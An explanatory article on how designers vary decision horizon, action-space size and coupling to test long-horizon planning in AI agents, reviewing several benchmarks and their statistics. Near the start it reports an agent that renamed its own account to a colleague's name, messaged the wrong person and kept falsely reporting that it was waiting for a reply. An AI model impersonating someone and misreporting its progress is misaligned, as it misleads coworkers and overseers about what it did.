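# Difficulty axes for testing long-horizon planning in AI agents: decision horizon, action-space size and coupling between decisions

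## Agents, decision sequences and difficulty levels

Long-horizon planning means choosing actions to reach a result many decisions away. Language models now use software tools to work on such tasks, sometimes for days, and researchers test their planning on tasks of graded difficulty. A difficulty axis is a property of a task that designers deliberately vary to make the task harder. The three main axes are the number of decisions in the sequence (the decision horizon), the number of actions available at each decision (the action-space size), and the coupling between decisions, which is the degree to which the best choice at one point depends on choices at others.

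### How an agent works

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. To run a shop or repair a program, it needs a harness, which is software that tells it which tools exist, carries out the tool calls it writes and returns the results. The harness also holds the prompts, any memory that outlasts a single call to the model, and the loop that calls the model again. The model and harness together make an agent. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) repeats the programmer Simon Willison's definition, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) splits the loop into five operations: the agent perceives its surroundings, keeps track of the task, decides, acts, and adjusts to the feedback. A chatbot answering a single question lacks this loop, and so does a script that runs the same steps whatever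 results it gets.

Some writers, such as Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) in *The Horizon Gap*, use "agent" more narrowly to mean only the part that picks the next action, and treat the harness as separate. The wider sense is safer for testing because a score always measures the model and harness together. Guo and colleagues point to SWE-agent, a programming agent whose designers substantially improved its results by redesigning the interface between model and computer without changing the model.

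The state is everything about the situation that affects what can happen next. An action is what the agent does at a decision point, and an observation is what it sees afterwards. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) write a whole run as the sequence x₀, a₀, o₁, x₁, a₁, o₂, x₂ and so on, where x is a state, a is an action and o is an observation. This sequence is called the trajectory.

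One example comes from a simulated software company. The agent had to use the company chat to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. Instead, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Turner had never received a message, but the agent acted on its belief that the question had arrived.

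A gap of that kind can open because an agent rarely sees the whole state, a condition called partial observability. As *Represented but Not Used* (2026) formulates it, the agent chooses on the basis of its history of observations and not of the underlying state. Two quite different states can look the same from inside, and the agent then has to remember something, or go and check, to tell them apart. (The waiting agent had less excuse, since two of its observations displayed evidence of the mistake.)

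Feedback on an action may also arrive many decisions later, or only as a single score at the end, which *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026) describes as typical. Wang and colleagues measured a related delay in 95 failed runs, using a language model as annotator. The median fault entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and its visible symptom was 67% of the run. The sample contains only failures, all from systems of several cooperating agents, so it can't show how often agents in general make errors, but it gives an idea of how long a mistake can go unnoticed.

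### A shop with one cash balance

Suppose an agent runs a small shop for T days. Each morning it picks one of A stocking options and pays for it from a single cash balance. The state includes the cash, the stock and customer demand for each product. The agent sees the cash and the day's sales but not the demand, and some goods sell only days after the agent buys them.

With A choices on each of T days, the number of possible plans is A to the power T. Ten options over five days give 10⁵ = 100,000 plans. Adding a sixth day raises that to a million, while adding an eleventh option instead raises it only to 161,051. These counts are upper limits because the shop cannot always afford every option.

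The formula contains T and A, two of the three things a designer can change. The third is how much one day's choice affects the other days, which can vary widely without changing the number of possible plans. If the owner resets the till to the same sum every morning and throws away whatever did not sell, no day affects any other. The agent can then find the best plan by comparing ten options on each of five days, for a total of 50 comparisons.

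If cash carries over from one day to the next, Monday's purchase affects what the agent can buy later in the week. Suppose the till holds 100 on Monday. One option costs 40 and returns 60 the same evening, while another costs 100 and returns 150 on Thursday morning. The second earns more as a single purchase, a profit of 50 against 20, but it leaves no cash for Tuesday or Wednesday. An agent that takes the first option on all three days has a profit of 60 by Thursday, so to choose well on Monday it has to consider what it could buy through Wednesday.

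A planner doesn't need to examine all 100,000 plans if cash is the only thing that carries over from one day to the next. It can start from the last day and work backwards, finding the best option for each balance the shop might have. With 200 possible balances, that takes at most 5 × 200 × 10 = 10,000 comparisons. Uncertainty increases the number of possible plans. If each evening turns out either busy or quiet, a complete plan needs a choice for every history the agent might have seen, which means one on the first day, two on the second, then four, eight and sixteen. With 10 options for each of these 31 choices, there are 10³¹ conditional plans. A to the power T counts only fixed sequences of actions, and it is a poor guide to how hard the planning is unless one also knows what links the days and what the agent can see.

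Researchers have built full-sized versions of this shop. *MerchantBench* (2026) gives an agent 26 tools for running an online store and hides demand and future order outcomes. *RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a supermarket with 96 products, five possible suppliers for each, a starting budget of 30,000 and rent of 600 a day. The agent sees a supplier's price immediately but can judge its quality only from later returns and reviews. In work published in June 2026, the team tested seven models over 180 simulated days and reported each model's best run. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 kept the store open to the end, while the others closed after 58 to 130 days. GPT-5.5 had the highest final net worth of the seven, about 24,350, which was less than it started with. A hand-written policy reached about 131,500, but it could read simulator data that the agents could not.

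So the agents ran the store badly, even at their best. But because RetailBench combines a long horizon, many possible actions and decisions that affect later days through stock and cash, a low score does not show which of these the agents failed to handle.

### Why designers build levels

The usual way to handle tasks of uneven difficulty is to stratify them, which means sorting them into levels, or building them in levels, along one or more difficulty axes. *AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a timetable with gaps. For each gap, the agent must find the one item among 25 candidates that satisfies both the gap's own rules and the rules for the whole timetable. The benchmark varies the number of gaps, from 1 to 21, separately from the number of decoys, which are candidates that satisfy the gap's own rules but break a rule for the whole timetable. Six settings for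 gaps and nine for decoys make 54 combinations, so each model gets a grid of scores instead of a single average. Yang and colleagues argue that an average over uneven tasks can mislead, because a model can earn a good average on short, easy tasks while failing the long, hard ones.

Difficulty levels also keep a test informative. In item response theory, the statistics behind much school testing, the information that a pass-or-fail question yields about ability is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the chance of success. This product falls from 0.25 at P = 0.5 to about 0.02 at P = 0.98, so a question that a model gets right 98% of the time yields roughly a thirteenth as much information as one it gets right half the time. The same is true of a question it gets right only 2% of the time. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure of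 information to choose which questions to put to a model.

Tests become less able to distinguish between top models as models improve. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* and found nearly half of them saturated, meaning that scores no longer reliably separate the top models and are close to the highest level observed. They use "stagnation" for cases where top models cluster together without being near a ceiling. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, acknowledged in January that relatively few tasks in its revised set still challenged the newest models. It grades tasks by how long a human expert needs to complete them, and since May its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

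A second use is to find where an agent breaks down. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, had agents follow a hidden chain of nodes, where each node reveals the next only on inspection, and varied the length of the chain. Three of the nine models had these success rates:

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
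| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |

All three models scored perfectly at four steps, so a test that stopped there would have rated them equal. At eight steps their scores are far apart. The scores appear to be fractions of about 15 trials, so the change of order between the last two models at sixteen steps may be noise. These models are also old and well behind the best of late 2026, so the lengths at which they fail are a poor guide to where current models would fail. Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model in the study, scored zero at every length, a flat result that could be mistaken for stable performance.

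The breaking point also depends on the kind of work. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks step by step in four domains and note that agents controlling a robot can collapse after a few steps, while web agents hold up at similar step counts. How agents fail can change with the difficulty level too. In *SkillHorizon*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) built 1,050 business tasks at increasing workloads. On the larger tasks, agents more often submitted a failed answer with much of the work undone and tool calls unused.

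Owners also have to decide how long to leave an agent unsupervised. An owner who checks the shop once a week leaves the agent to make seven decisions in a row with nobody to catch a mistake, and its record over two days is weak evidence that it can be left that long. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) defines autonomy as the share of decisions an agent takes without a person. It describes a ten-day research project that a human attended once a day. The agent was activated 211 times to decide what to do and escalated 25 matters. The project succeeded, but it is a single case, and the agent relied on an elaborate harness.

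Test levels do not directly determine how much an agent should be allowed to do unsupervised. METR warns that a two-hour time horizon describes the difficulty of tasks an agent can complete half the time, not how long it can act by itself. A 50% success rate would also be a low standard for letting an agent work unsupervised.

### When something else changes too

Designers of difficulty levels need to understand what makes each level harder. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of English and Korean puzzles, includes questions about family relationships. From the easy tier to the hard one, the chain of reasoning shrinks from four or five links to two or three, yet accuracy falls from 77% to 31%. The hard tier also has far more irrelevant dialogue (112 utterances compared with 15) and finer distinctions between relatives. Each of these differences is a confound, meaning something that changes along with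 the axis being tested and could itself explain the result. Because of them, plotting accuracy against chain length alone would make longer chains look easier.

Lengthening the shop task from five days to fifty gives the agent ten times as many decisions, but it also makes the record of past days that the model has to read about ten times longer. If the score drops, the cause may be the extra decisions or the extra text.

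Adding unrelated text to an agent's history can lower its success rate even when the task stays the same. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*, split web tasks into two parts, the second of which relied on the first, and inserted records of unrelated tasks in between. With 150,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of history, success fell from 46% to 21% for o4-mini and from 44% to 3% for GPT-4.1. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports substantial losses on question answering, mathematics and coding even when the models retrieved everything relevant, so trouble finding the first part in the longer history may not fully explain the drop.

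Those were 2025 models, and newer ones resist better, up to a point. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) ran the same tasks with the same graders, either from a fresh start or one after another in a single session. With a limit of 200,000 tokens on what the model could read at once, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed within two percentage points of their fresh-start averages, while DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9 points. On programming tasks with a limit of a million tokens, which kept far more raw history in view, all three fell below their fresh-start scores, by 7.1, 4.3 and 15.1 points respectively. A designer who wants the fifty-day shop to measure the effect of more decisions therefore needs to compare it with the five-day shop preceded by forty-five days' worth of irrelevant records.

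## A wargame benchmark that names all three axes

WGSR-Bench, released in June 2025, tests language models on strategy in wargames, simulated battles between two sides. It describes its planning tasks by decision horizon, action space and the coupling between decisions. It reports that models fail on long campaigns but provides little evidence for this, and most of the benchmark asks models questions about battles without having them fight any.

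### What the test contains

The benchmark has 1,208 question-and-answer pairs. Some are about what is happening on the map, and others are about what kind of opponent the model faces and what that opponent will do next. The planning part, PGG-Bench, has 364 items covering 28 kinds of decision. Each item combines a picture of a battlefield on a hexagonal grid with text about the forces, the recent moves and the constraints on each side. The model answers multiple-choice questions and writes plans in its own words.

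The items draw on replays, which are records of wargames played by people or programs. This is a strength because positions from actual play contain the clutter and half-finished manoeuvres that invented puzzles tend to lack.

Another language model, Qwen-2.5-VL-72B, grades the answers. It gives one to five points each for factual correctness, logical consistency, adherence to the principles of the game, prediction of outcomes, and clarity and completeness, plus a bonus point for originality. A weighted sum turns these into a score from 0 to 100. The weights change with the complexity of the task, so scores on short and long tasks may not be comparable. The grader also reads a plan without playing it out, so a persuasive plan that would lose the battle can still score well. One of the models tested, Qwen 2.5 VL, belongs to the same model family as the grader.

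### Two axes in numbers and one in words

The designers put the decision horizon at 3 to 6 steps for a single round and 150 to 250 for a whole campaign, with a maximum of 361. The action space has 300 to 500 actions in standard scenarios and 1,000 to 3,000 at each decision point in combat. Even the smallest of these tasks is large compared with the shop with ten stocking options, because 300 actions over three steps allow up to 27 million sequences.

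The designers describe levels of coupling but don't quantify them. They distinguish fairly isolated choices from strategies with several phases, in which early decisions tightly limit later ones. This description is sensible, but other researchers can't use it to sort new tasks into the same levels. Measuring coupling is possible, at least in simpler games. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) generated two-player betting games and used repeated random simulation to place each one on five complexity axes. One axis, temporal contingency, appears close to coupling. Among games selected as hard on that axis alone, the gap between the best and worst models was 1.6 times the gap across all games.

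WGSR-Bench notes that its action space also grows with the horizon. It adds a scale of "cognitive load" that runs from short chains of reasoning to long chains with several agents to coordinate and information missing. Task length, the number of units to direct and the amount of hidden information are therefore confounded, and only a design that varies one property at a time could separate their effects.

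### Scores for people and models

Three groups of people answered the planning items alongside four models, with these results:

| Participant | Overall | Non-cooperative games | Incomplete information | Sequential games | Coalition coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite humans | 92.3 | 91.5 | 93.8 | 92.1 | 94.2 |
| Expert humans | 80.7 | 79.2 | 82.1 | 81.3 | 78.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.0 | 58.2 | 63.1 | 59.4 | 61.2 |
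| Claude 3.7 | 56.9 | 61.5 | 60.5 | 58.5 | 50.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL | 51.1 | 58.8 | 55.6 | 48.3 | 51.4 |
| Average humans | 45.0 | 42.8 | 46.5 | 44.7 | 43.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 30.0 | 24.6 | 32.0 | 35.7 | 33.1 |

The human groups make the scores easier to interpret. Elite players reached 92.3, so the questions have answers that the grader scores highly, and impossible questions can't explain the models' lower scores. Average players scored below three of the four models, which all date from 2025.

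The comparison between people and models may not be even. The human participants watched slide presentations, made decisions over several rounds, saw the consequences and then wrote an analysis of the game. The designers state that people and models received identical scenarios, but they describe the interactive rounds only for people. If the models had no such rounds, some of the experts' lead could come from seeing the consequences of their decisions.

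The results by game type give little sign that the models were especially weak at chains of decisions. Elite players led GPT-4.1 by 33.3 points in non-cooperative games, 30.7 in games with incomplete information, 32.7 in sequential games and 33.0 in coalition games. Gemini 2.5 did best in sequential games. Sequential games can be short, so these results do not test the effect of length, although they are the closest to such a test in the published tables.

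### The reported fall beyond 150 steps

The designers report that the models' accuracy falls from 60–70% on sequences of 50–100 steps to 35–40% on complete campaigns of more than 150 steps. They attribute the fall to architectural limits that keep the models from maintaining a coherent strategy over a long context, rather than to a general failure of reasoning.

The designers report these figures in a paragraph of discussion, with no table of results by length. They don't specify which models the figures cover, how many items fall in each range, or whether "accuracy" means correct multiple-choice answers or the grader's score. The range of 50 to 100 steps is not one of the levels in their account of complexity, which goes from single rounds to whole campaigns. They publish no results by number of actions or degree of coupling.

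The number of questions in each range matters a good deal. If each range had 20 independent pass-or-fail questions, a fall from 65% to 37.5% would be less than two standard errors, which chance could produce fairly easily. With 100 questions in each range, it would be about four standard errors, and chance would be a poor explanation. The benchmark has enough questions for either number per range.

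Even a well-established fall in scores could come from the larger action space of long campaigns, or from a longer history. The models also have to read the map from a picture, and some did this badly. On WGSR-Bench's situation-awareness tasks, Qwen-VL-Max scored between 12.5% and 69.2%, depending on the type of task. A model that gets a tank battalion's position wrong will write a bad plan however well it can think ahead. WGSR-Bench attributes the fall to the architecture but reports no comparison that rules out these other causes.

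The same benchmark also includes questions about opponents. DeepSeek R1 scored 84.0 at recognising players who pursue long-term rewards, level with professional humans at 83.3, but only 45.2 at recognising players who pursue short-term ones, where the professionals scored 87.8. The designers suggest that training on text biases models towards long-range planning. The high long-term score is compatible with a weakness in long campaigns, because recognising a patient opponent is a different task from planning 200 moves. It may also be partly due to a habit of answering "long-term" when in doubt.

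Later work has not settled the matter. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, criticise WGSR-Bench for leaving out the laws of war and the limits of battlefield hardware, and mark it as lacking material from real conflicts, but they do not discuss the figures on campaign length. Their 136 scenarios come from wars since 1945, but they reduce the largest and longest conflicts to local engagements within a narrow time window, so their benchmark would not test the claim either. Nobody seems to have published WGSR-Bench results for newer models by number of steps.

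### Answering questions about a campaign and playing one

A model answering a question about a 200-step campaign only has to read the position and write one answer, while an agent playing the campaign has to make each move from the position its earlier moves have left it in.

Small error rates matter much more in play than in a written plan. If a single mistake were enough to lose, an agent that got each step right 99.4% of the time would survive 75 steps in 64% of campaigns and 200 steps in only 30%. The fall in WGSR-Bench is about the same size, but the resemblance means little, because a model writing a plan never has to recover from a mistake on the board. A long plan can contain many mistakes too, but it can't be used to measure how quickly mistakes build up in play or how well an agent repairs them.

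There is good evidence from outside wargames that judging an action and carrying it out are different abilities. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) describes a "knowing-doing gap", in which a model can work out what to do but fails to do it. In the experiment, Gemma2 27B had to calculate a value for each option in a repeated choice and then act on its calculations. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in grid worlds, where models often represented the relevant information more reliably than they acted on it.

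The clearest comparison is in *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which tested three agents on office-type tasks such as refunding a duplicate charge. The agents saw the same cases in two forms. When they had to judge whether a proposed action should go ahead, all three were right at least 95% of the time. When they had to gather the evidence with their tools and then take one correct action, none succeeded in more than 52% of cases.

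The ten agents in the study had more trouble gathering evidence than choosing the right action. Each acted before it had the evidence it needed in 37% to 67% of the runs where it attempted an action. Once the evidence was complete, nine of the ten took the right action at least 93% of the time. Some of this gap comes from strict scoring, which failed an agent that issued a correct refund without checking first. The result still bears directly on WGSR-Bench, because its questions supply the map, the forces and the recent moves, much of which an agent in the field would have to find out for itself.

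WGSR-Bench includes one agent that plays the wargame. A model from the Chinese company Zhipu sets objectives from what it observes, and hand-written rules turn them into plans. The agent was not yet connected to the benchmark's three question-answering tasks. It played in 16 scenarios against red and blue demonstration opponents, and averaging the results gives a win rate of about 41%. It won 63% of its games against blue and 19% against red. In one scenario it won every game against blue and none against red, which suggests that its side or its opponent mattered a great deal.

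Readers can't use the win rates to confirm the reported fall in performance as scenarios get longer, because the table identifies scenarios by code number and doesn't give their steps, action counts or coupling. They also can't check whether models that answer planning questions well play well, because the ranking on those questions omits the Zhipu model, which leaves no model with both a planning score and a win rate.

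Win rates also depend on the harness. *Decision Technology Based on Large Language Model for Wargame* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate wargame agent built by some of the same researchers. It plans for teams and individual units, passes messages between teams, keeps a memory and reflects on lost games. The agent won 81.0% of its games against three opponents, compared with 78.0% without memory and 74.4% without coordination between teams. These drops show that some of its success came from outside the language model. The gap between 41% and 81% doesn't measure the value of the better harness, because the scenarios differ from those in WGSR-Bench.

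A newer benchmark, STAR, tests models only through play. In *Beyond Scaling*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models fight one another on a 15-by-15 hexagonal grid, where each side sees only part of the field. Kimi-K2-Thinking won all its matches when turns had no time limit, but only 21% in real time, because the battle continued while it was thinking. *Beyond Scaling* calls this a gap between strategy and execution. Much of the gap comes from speed, which depends partly on the servers running the model, and the two rankings also involve different sets of opponents. The result is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the plans, but it does show that acting can require speed, which untimed questions don't test.

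STAR also shows that game length can depend heavily on the model playing. Qwen3-32B took 43 actions per game, while the faster Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct took 492.

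## Decision horizon: what is counted as length

In STAR, one model took 43 actions per game and another took 492. Such counts depend on the agent as well as the task, so they can't measure the task's length, and test designers need two separate numbers. The required horizon is the fewest effective actions that can complete a task, and a designer can set it in advance. The realised horizon is the number of actions an agent took, including retries and detours.

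### Required and realised horizon

In their study of failed runs, Wang and colleagues mention a task of 20 operations that takes 80 because the agent keeps failing and retrying. The task's required horizon is 20, and the run's realised horizon is 80. The extra 60 actions are evidence about the agent or its tools, and they don't mean that the task required planning 80 steps ahead.

Confusing the number of steps a task requires with the number an agent takes can make length seem to reduce success when it doesn't. Suppose an agent attempts the same twenty-step task 100 times. In 50 runs it succeeds in 20 steps. In the other 50 it gets into trouble, takes 80 steps and succeeds only half the time. A plot of success against steps taken would fall from 100% to 50%, although the task never changed and the trouble caused the extra steps.

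Agents often take far more steps than they need. Wang and Li (2026), in *Compiling and Benchmarking Task-State Horizons for Embodied Agents*, tested 15 models on simulated household jobs such as packing food and putting away cosmetics. The shortest solutions averaged about 22 actions. On the tabletop jobs, GPT-5.5 averaged 40 steps and GPT-5.4 about 70, partly because the tests sometimes undid an agent's work. GPT-5.4 reached the 100-step limit in more than half of these runs. A short run isn't necessarily a good one, since two Qwen models often stopped before finishing the job.

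*Odysseys*, a benchmark of long web tasks, measures efficiency by dividing an agent's marks by its steps. The strongest models completed 44.5% of the tasks, but frontier agents earned only 1.15% of the marks per step. At that rate, a full score would take about 87 steps. Whether 87 steps is wasteful depends on the required horizon, because an agent can't average more than 1.25% per step on a task that needs 80.

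Some retries are unavoidable. If a server rejects half of all requests at random, even a perfect agent needs about 40 attempts to get 20 accepted. The required horizon is still 20, because it counts only effective actions, but a fair step limit would have to be well above 20.

The required horizon depends on the available actions as well as the task. An agent with a command line can replace a word in 300 files with one command, so the required horizon is one. An agent that can edit only one file at a time needs at least 300 actions for the same job. A benchmark that adds macro-actions such as scripts therefore makes its tasks shorter. A single action can also involve many choices. If each file needs a different edit, the agent may still write one script, but it has to read the files first and make a separate choice for each.

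Hidden information also makes "fewest" ambiguous. In one of Wang and Li's examples, an agent has to put a lipstick in a bag. If the lipstick is in one of four closed drawers, a solver that knows the right drawer opens only that one, while an agent that has to search opens 2.5 drawers on average. Wang and Li take their shortest solutions from an oracle, a program that works from the full state of the scene. Such a count is a lower limit that an agent with a partial view may be able to reach only by luck.

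### Turns, tokens and simulated days

Most published figures for length count something other than required actions. The agent that waited for a reply from Alex Turner took 98 actions over 22 minutes, but Wang and colleagues point out that only two of them changed anything outside the agent. Counting turns, meaning passes through the agent's loop, makes such a run look long even though it had few effects.

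*UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows how much these counts can differ. Its agents run experiments to discover hidden rules. In one environment, every agent was allowed 50 experiments, not counting note-taking or running Python code, but both tool calls and tokens varied between agents by a factor of about two. GLM-4.5 made 54 tool calls on average and Qwen3-235B made 99, while Kimi K2's transcripts averaged about 28,000 tokens and Gemini 2.5 Pro's about 64,000.

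An agent that can choose when to stop also chooses its own realised horizon. In an environment about alien genetics, DeepSeek-V3 averaged 71 tool calls when the number of experiments was fixed and 12 when it was not. Its score was slightly higher in the shorter runs, so most of the calls in the longer runs were of little use.

Context length is how much text the model reads at once. It can differ from the total number of tokens in a run because a harness can drop or summarise old text. Runs of Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, exceed 20 million tokens, although the decisions are simple. This total is twenty times the larger of the two limits in Froger and colleagues' tests.

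The number of simulated days equals the number of decisions only if the agent makes exactly one decision a day, as in the shop with ten stocking options. In RetailBench the agent can place many orders in a day or none, so we can't tell from "180 days" how many decisions it made. Clock time has a similar problem, since a faster model can take more actions in the same hour.

### METR's time horizon

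METR measures a task's length by how long human experts take to complete it. Its suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software, with instructions such as "implement this function" or "train this classifier". According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), software engineers typically make about four timed attempts at a task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two engineers succeed in one hour and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. The time the AI takes is not counted.

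Each model then attempts each task about eight times, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes, and METR fits a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of human time. The curve has two parameters for each model:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) derives the horizon for any success rate p as h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon (the task length, in human time, at which the model succeeds half the time) and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is therefore h × (1/4)^(1/β). For a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, that is 4 hours if β is 1 but only 1 hour if β is 0.5. Until March 2026, METR's fit also contained a penalty term that METR now describes as a mistake, so older quoted values may differ from current ones for the same model.

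*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The newest estimates have reached METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurement. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends the trend to later dates and follows METR's fitting rule, which leaves out models above that limit. For those models, the data support only a lower bound of about 16 hours.

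The limit comes from the tasks, few of which are long. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks estimated at eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but the suite now has 228 tasks. Many of the human times are also estimates. The suite contains 66 software actions of under a minute and 162 longer tasks, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) counts only 96 of the longer tasks as having a measured human time. Researchers estimated the length of the other longer tasks because no human attempt had succeeded.

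Two tasks that take people the same amount of time can require very different numbers of decisions. For example, one engineer might spend an hour finding a single wrong line in a program, while another spends an hour correcting sixty customer records at a minute each. The first makes one edit after reading enough to find the line. The second makes sixty edits or writes a short script. Human time also includes waiting for programs to finish and looking up facts that a language model may already know. A model that fails on two-hour tasks may therefore be failing at one hard insight, a long series of easy steps, or something else that takes people two hours.

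*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), a study of mathematical programming puzzles, fitted both METR's curve and a simple exponential decay to the same results. The two fits gave closely matching model rankings and horizons of the same order of magnitude, although they rest on different assumptions about how success falls with time. A good fit therefore doesn't show why the longer tasks are harder.

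### HORIZON

HORIZON, the benchmark in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, lengthens tasks by adding required actions. Wang and colleagues begin with the intrinsic horizon (H*), which is the same as the required horizon. It is the smallest number of effective actions an optimal agent needs, and they obtain it from expert demonstrations, a solver or a formal specification. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 has an H* of 8, from the first search to the checkout, however many clicks a particular agent makes.

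Their other measure, compositional depth (s), is the largest number of decision points on any path through the task. A plain sequence of steps has a depth of 1. A task of the form "if A holds, do B, otherwise do C, then merge the results" has a depth of 3. Wang and colleagues announce three measures but define only these two.

Depth extension and breadth extension both lengthen tasks. Depth extension inserts steps that even an optimal agent can't skip, such as making a file read-only and verifying this before making it writable. The new horizon is the original task's horizon, H*(base), plus Δ(s), the number of actions added by level s. Each level typically adds one or two permission checks to an operating-system task, and may add two or three filtering operations to a database task. Breadth extension joins several independent tasks into one job. Its horizon is the sum of the separate horizons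 plus an overhead ε(s) for switching between tasks and checking that one hasn't disturbed another. For example, a robot that has stacked some cubes may have to check that it didn't knock over a cylinder.

The project website of Wang and colleagues gives the method and the range of levels for each domain:

| Domain | How tasks grow | Levels | Where success collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | Joining tasks | 1–4 | At very low levels |
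| Operating system | Inserting steps | 1–8 | At later levels |
| Database | Inserting steps | 1–8 | At later levels |
| Robot arms | Joining tasks | 1–5 | With the first increases |

The web and operating-system tasks started from ones that GPT-5-mini had solved, so the longer versions are unlikely to contain impossible parts. The full study covers more than 700 tasks and 3,100 trajectories. The plotted results are for GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025.

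In all four domains success held up or declined gently at first and then dropped sharply. The robot tasks have the most detailed published figures:

| Model | Shortest level | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 92.6% | 40.7% | 25.9% | 7.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96.3% | 25.9% | 11.1% | 3.7% |

These percentages match whole numbers of successes out of 27, which would fit nine tasks per level with three runs each. The overall fall is far too large to be chance, but its exact shape is uncertain. In the robot test, the model wrote its complete plan before the simulator carried it out, so it could not see a dropped cube and pick it up again. The test therefore measures how long a plan the model can write correctly, not how long an agent can keep acting.

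It is tempting to conclude from the domain results that web agents lose the thread sooner than operating-system agents. But a level is a different amount of work in each domain. Joining three web tasks of eight actions each gives at least 24 actions, while two rounds of extension typically add only two to four actions to an operating-system task. The web results could therefore collapse at a lower level and still hold up for more actions. A plot of success against H* would settle this, but the published plot uses s. The domains that collapse early are also the ones that grow by joining tasks, so the difference may come from the method of extension and not from the domain. (One figure caption describes the database tasks as joined too, which would weaken that pattern.)

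The label s is also somewhat confusing. Three errands done one after another are a plain sequence, with a compositional depth of 1 by the original definition, but breadth extension puts them at level 3. In the results, s is effectively the number of pieces in the task.

Wang and colleagues describe nested task sets as a way to keep neighbouring levels comparable. Each level contains all the tasks from the level below plus some longer ones, so even the highest levels include short tasks. Suppose each level adds ten tasks, and an agent solves all ten at level 1 but none of the longer ones. Its scores at levels 1 to 4 would be 100%, 50%, 33% and 25%, a fairly gradual decline even though it fails every task added after level 1. Scoring only the newly added tasks at each level would avoid this problem.

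The robot figures don't seem to follow this design. Even if Claude Sonnet 4 failed every new task while still solving the old ones, the second set would have to be almost four times as large as the first for its success rate to fall from 96% to 26%. Separate sets of nine tasks are a simpler explanation. The caption of the results plot also refers to sets of tasks with the same s, so it is unclear which curves, if any, include shorter tasks.

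Wang and colleagues also had a language model sort the failures into seven categories. They report that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer. Their main chart can't show that change because it breaks the failures down by domain, not length. It is consistent with the weaker finding that planning errors were common in every domain.

### One to five hidden rules

Luo and colleagues wanted to know whether agents scored badly on UltraHorizon because the reasoning was difficult or because the tasks were long. They used an environment called Mystery Grid, in which the agent moves around a 10-by-10 board of letters. Each letter has a hidden effect on the score or on the agent's energy. One letter in the standard version adds two points if the agent's step count is divisible by three and subtracts one otherwise. The agent explores, forms hypotheses and finally submits an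 explanation of what every letter does.

For the length experiment they varied the number of letters from one to five and allowed unlimited exploration. The agent earned 20 points for each rule it identified, and they divided its total by the maximum available. The only model in the experiment was GLM-4.5, from 2025. Multiplying each score by the number of rules gives the average number the agent found per run:

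| Hidden rules | Score (% of maximum) | Rules found per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.4 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 14.1 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 9.37 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 7.03 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 5.62 | 0.28 |

Luo and colleagues take the falling score as a sign that agents struggle mainly with sustaining reasoning and memory over long horizons, rather than with inferring individual rules. That is hard to accept because, as the last column shows, the agent found the same number of rules per run at every level from two rules to five. The score fell over that range because the maximum rose. Even the difference between 0.34 and 0.28 rules per run may be noise, since the figures are consistent with 32 runs at each level, with 11 rules found in total in the one-rule runs and nine at every other level.

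The extra rules did matter, because an agent that handled each rule as well as it handled a single one would have found about 1.7 out of five. Something stopped GLM-4.5 from using the additional letters. It may have lost track of its evidence, or been able to recognise only one easy kind of rule. It may also have explored too little. A second row of figures, apparently tool calls, rises from 46 with one rule to 88 with five, so the number of calls per rule fell from 46 to about 18. Inferring even a single rule was difficult for the agent, which failed about two times in three when there was only one to find.

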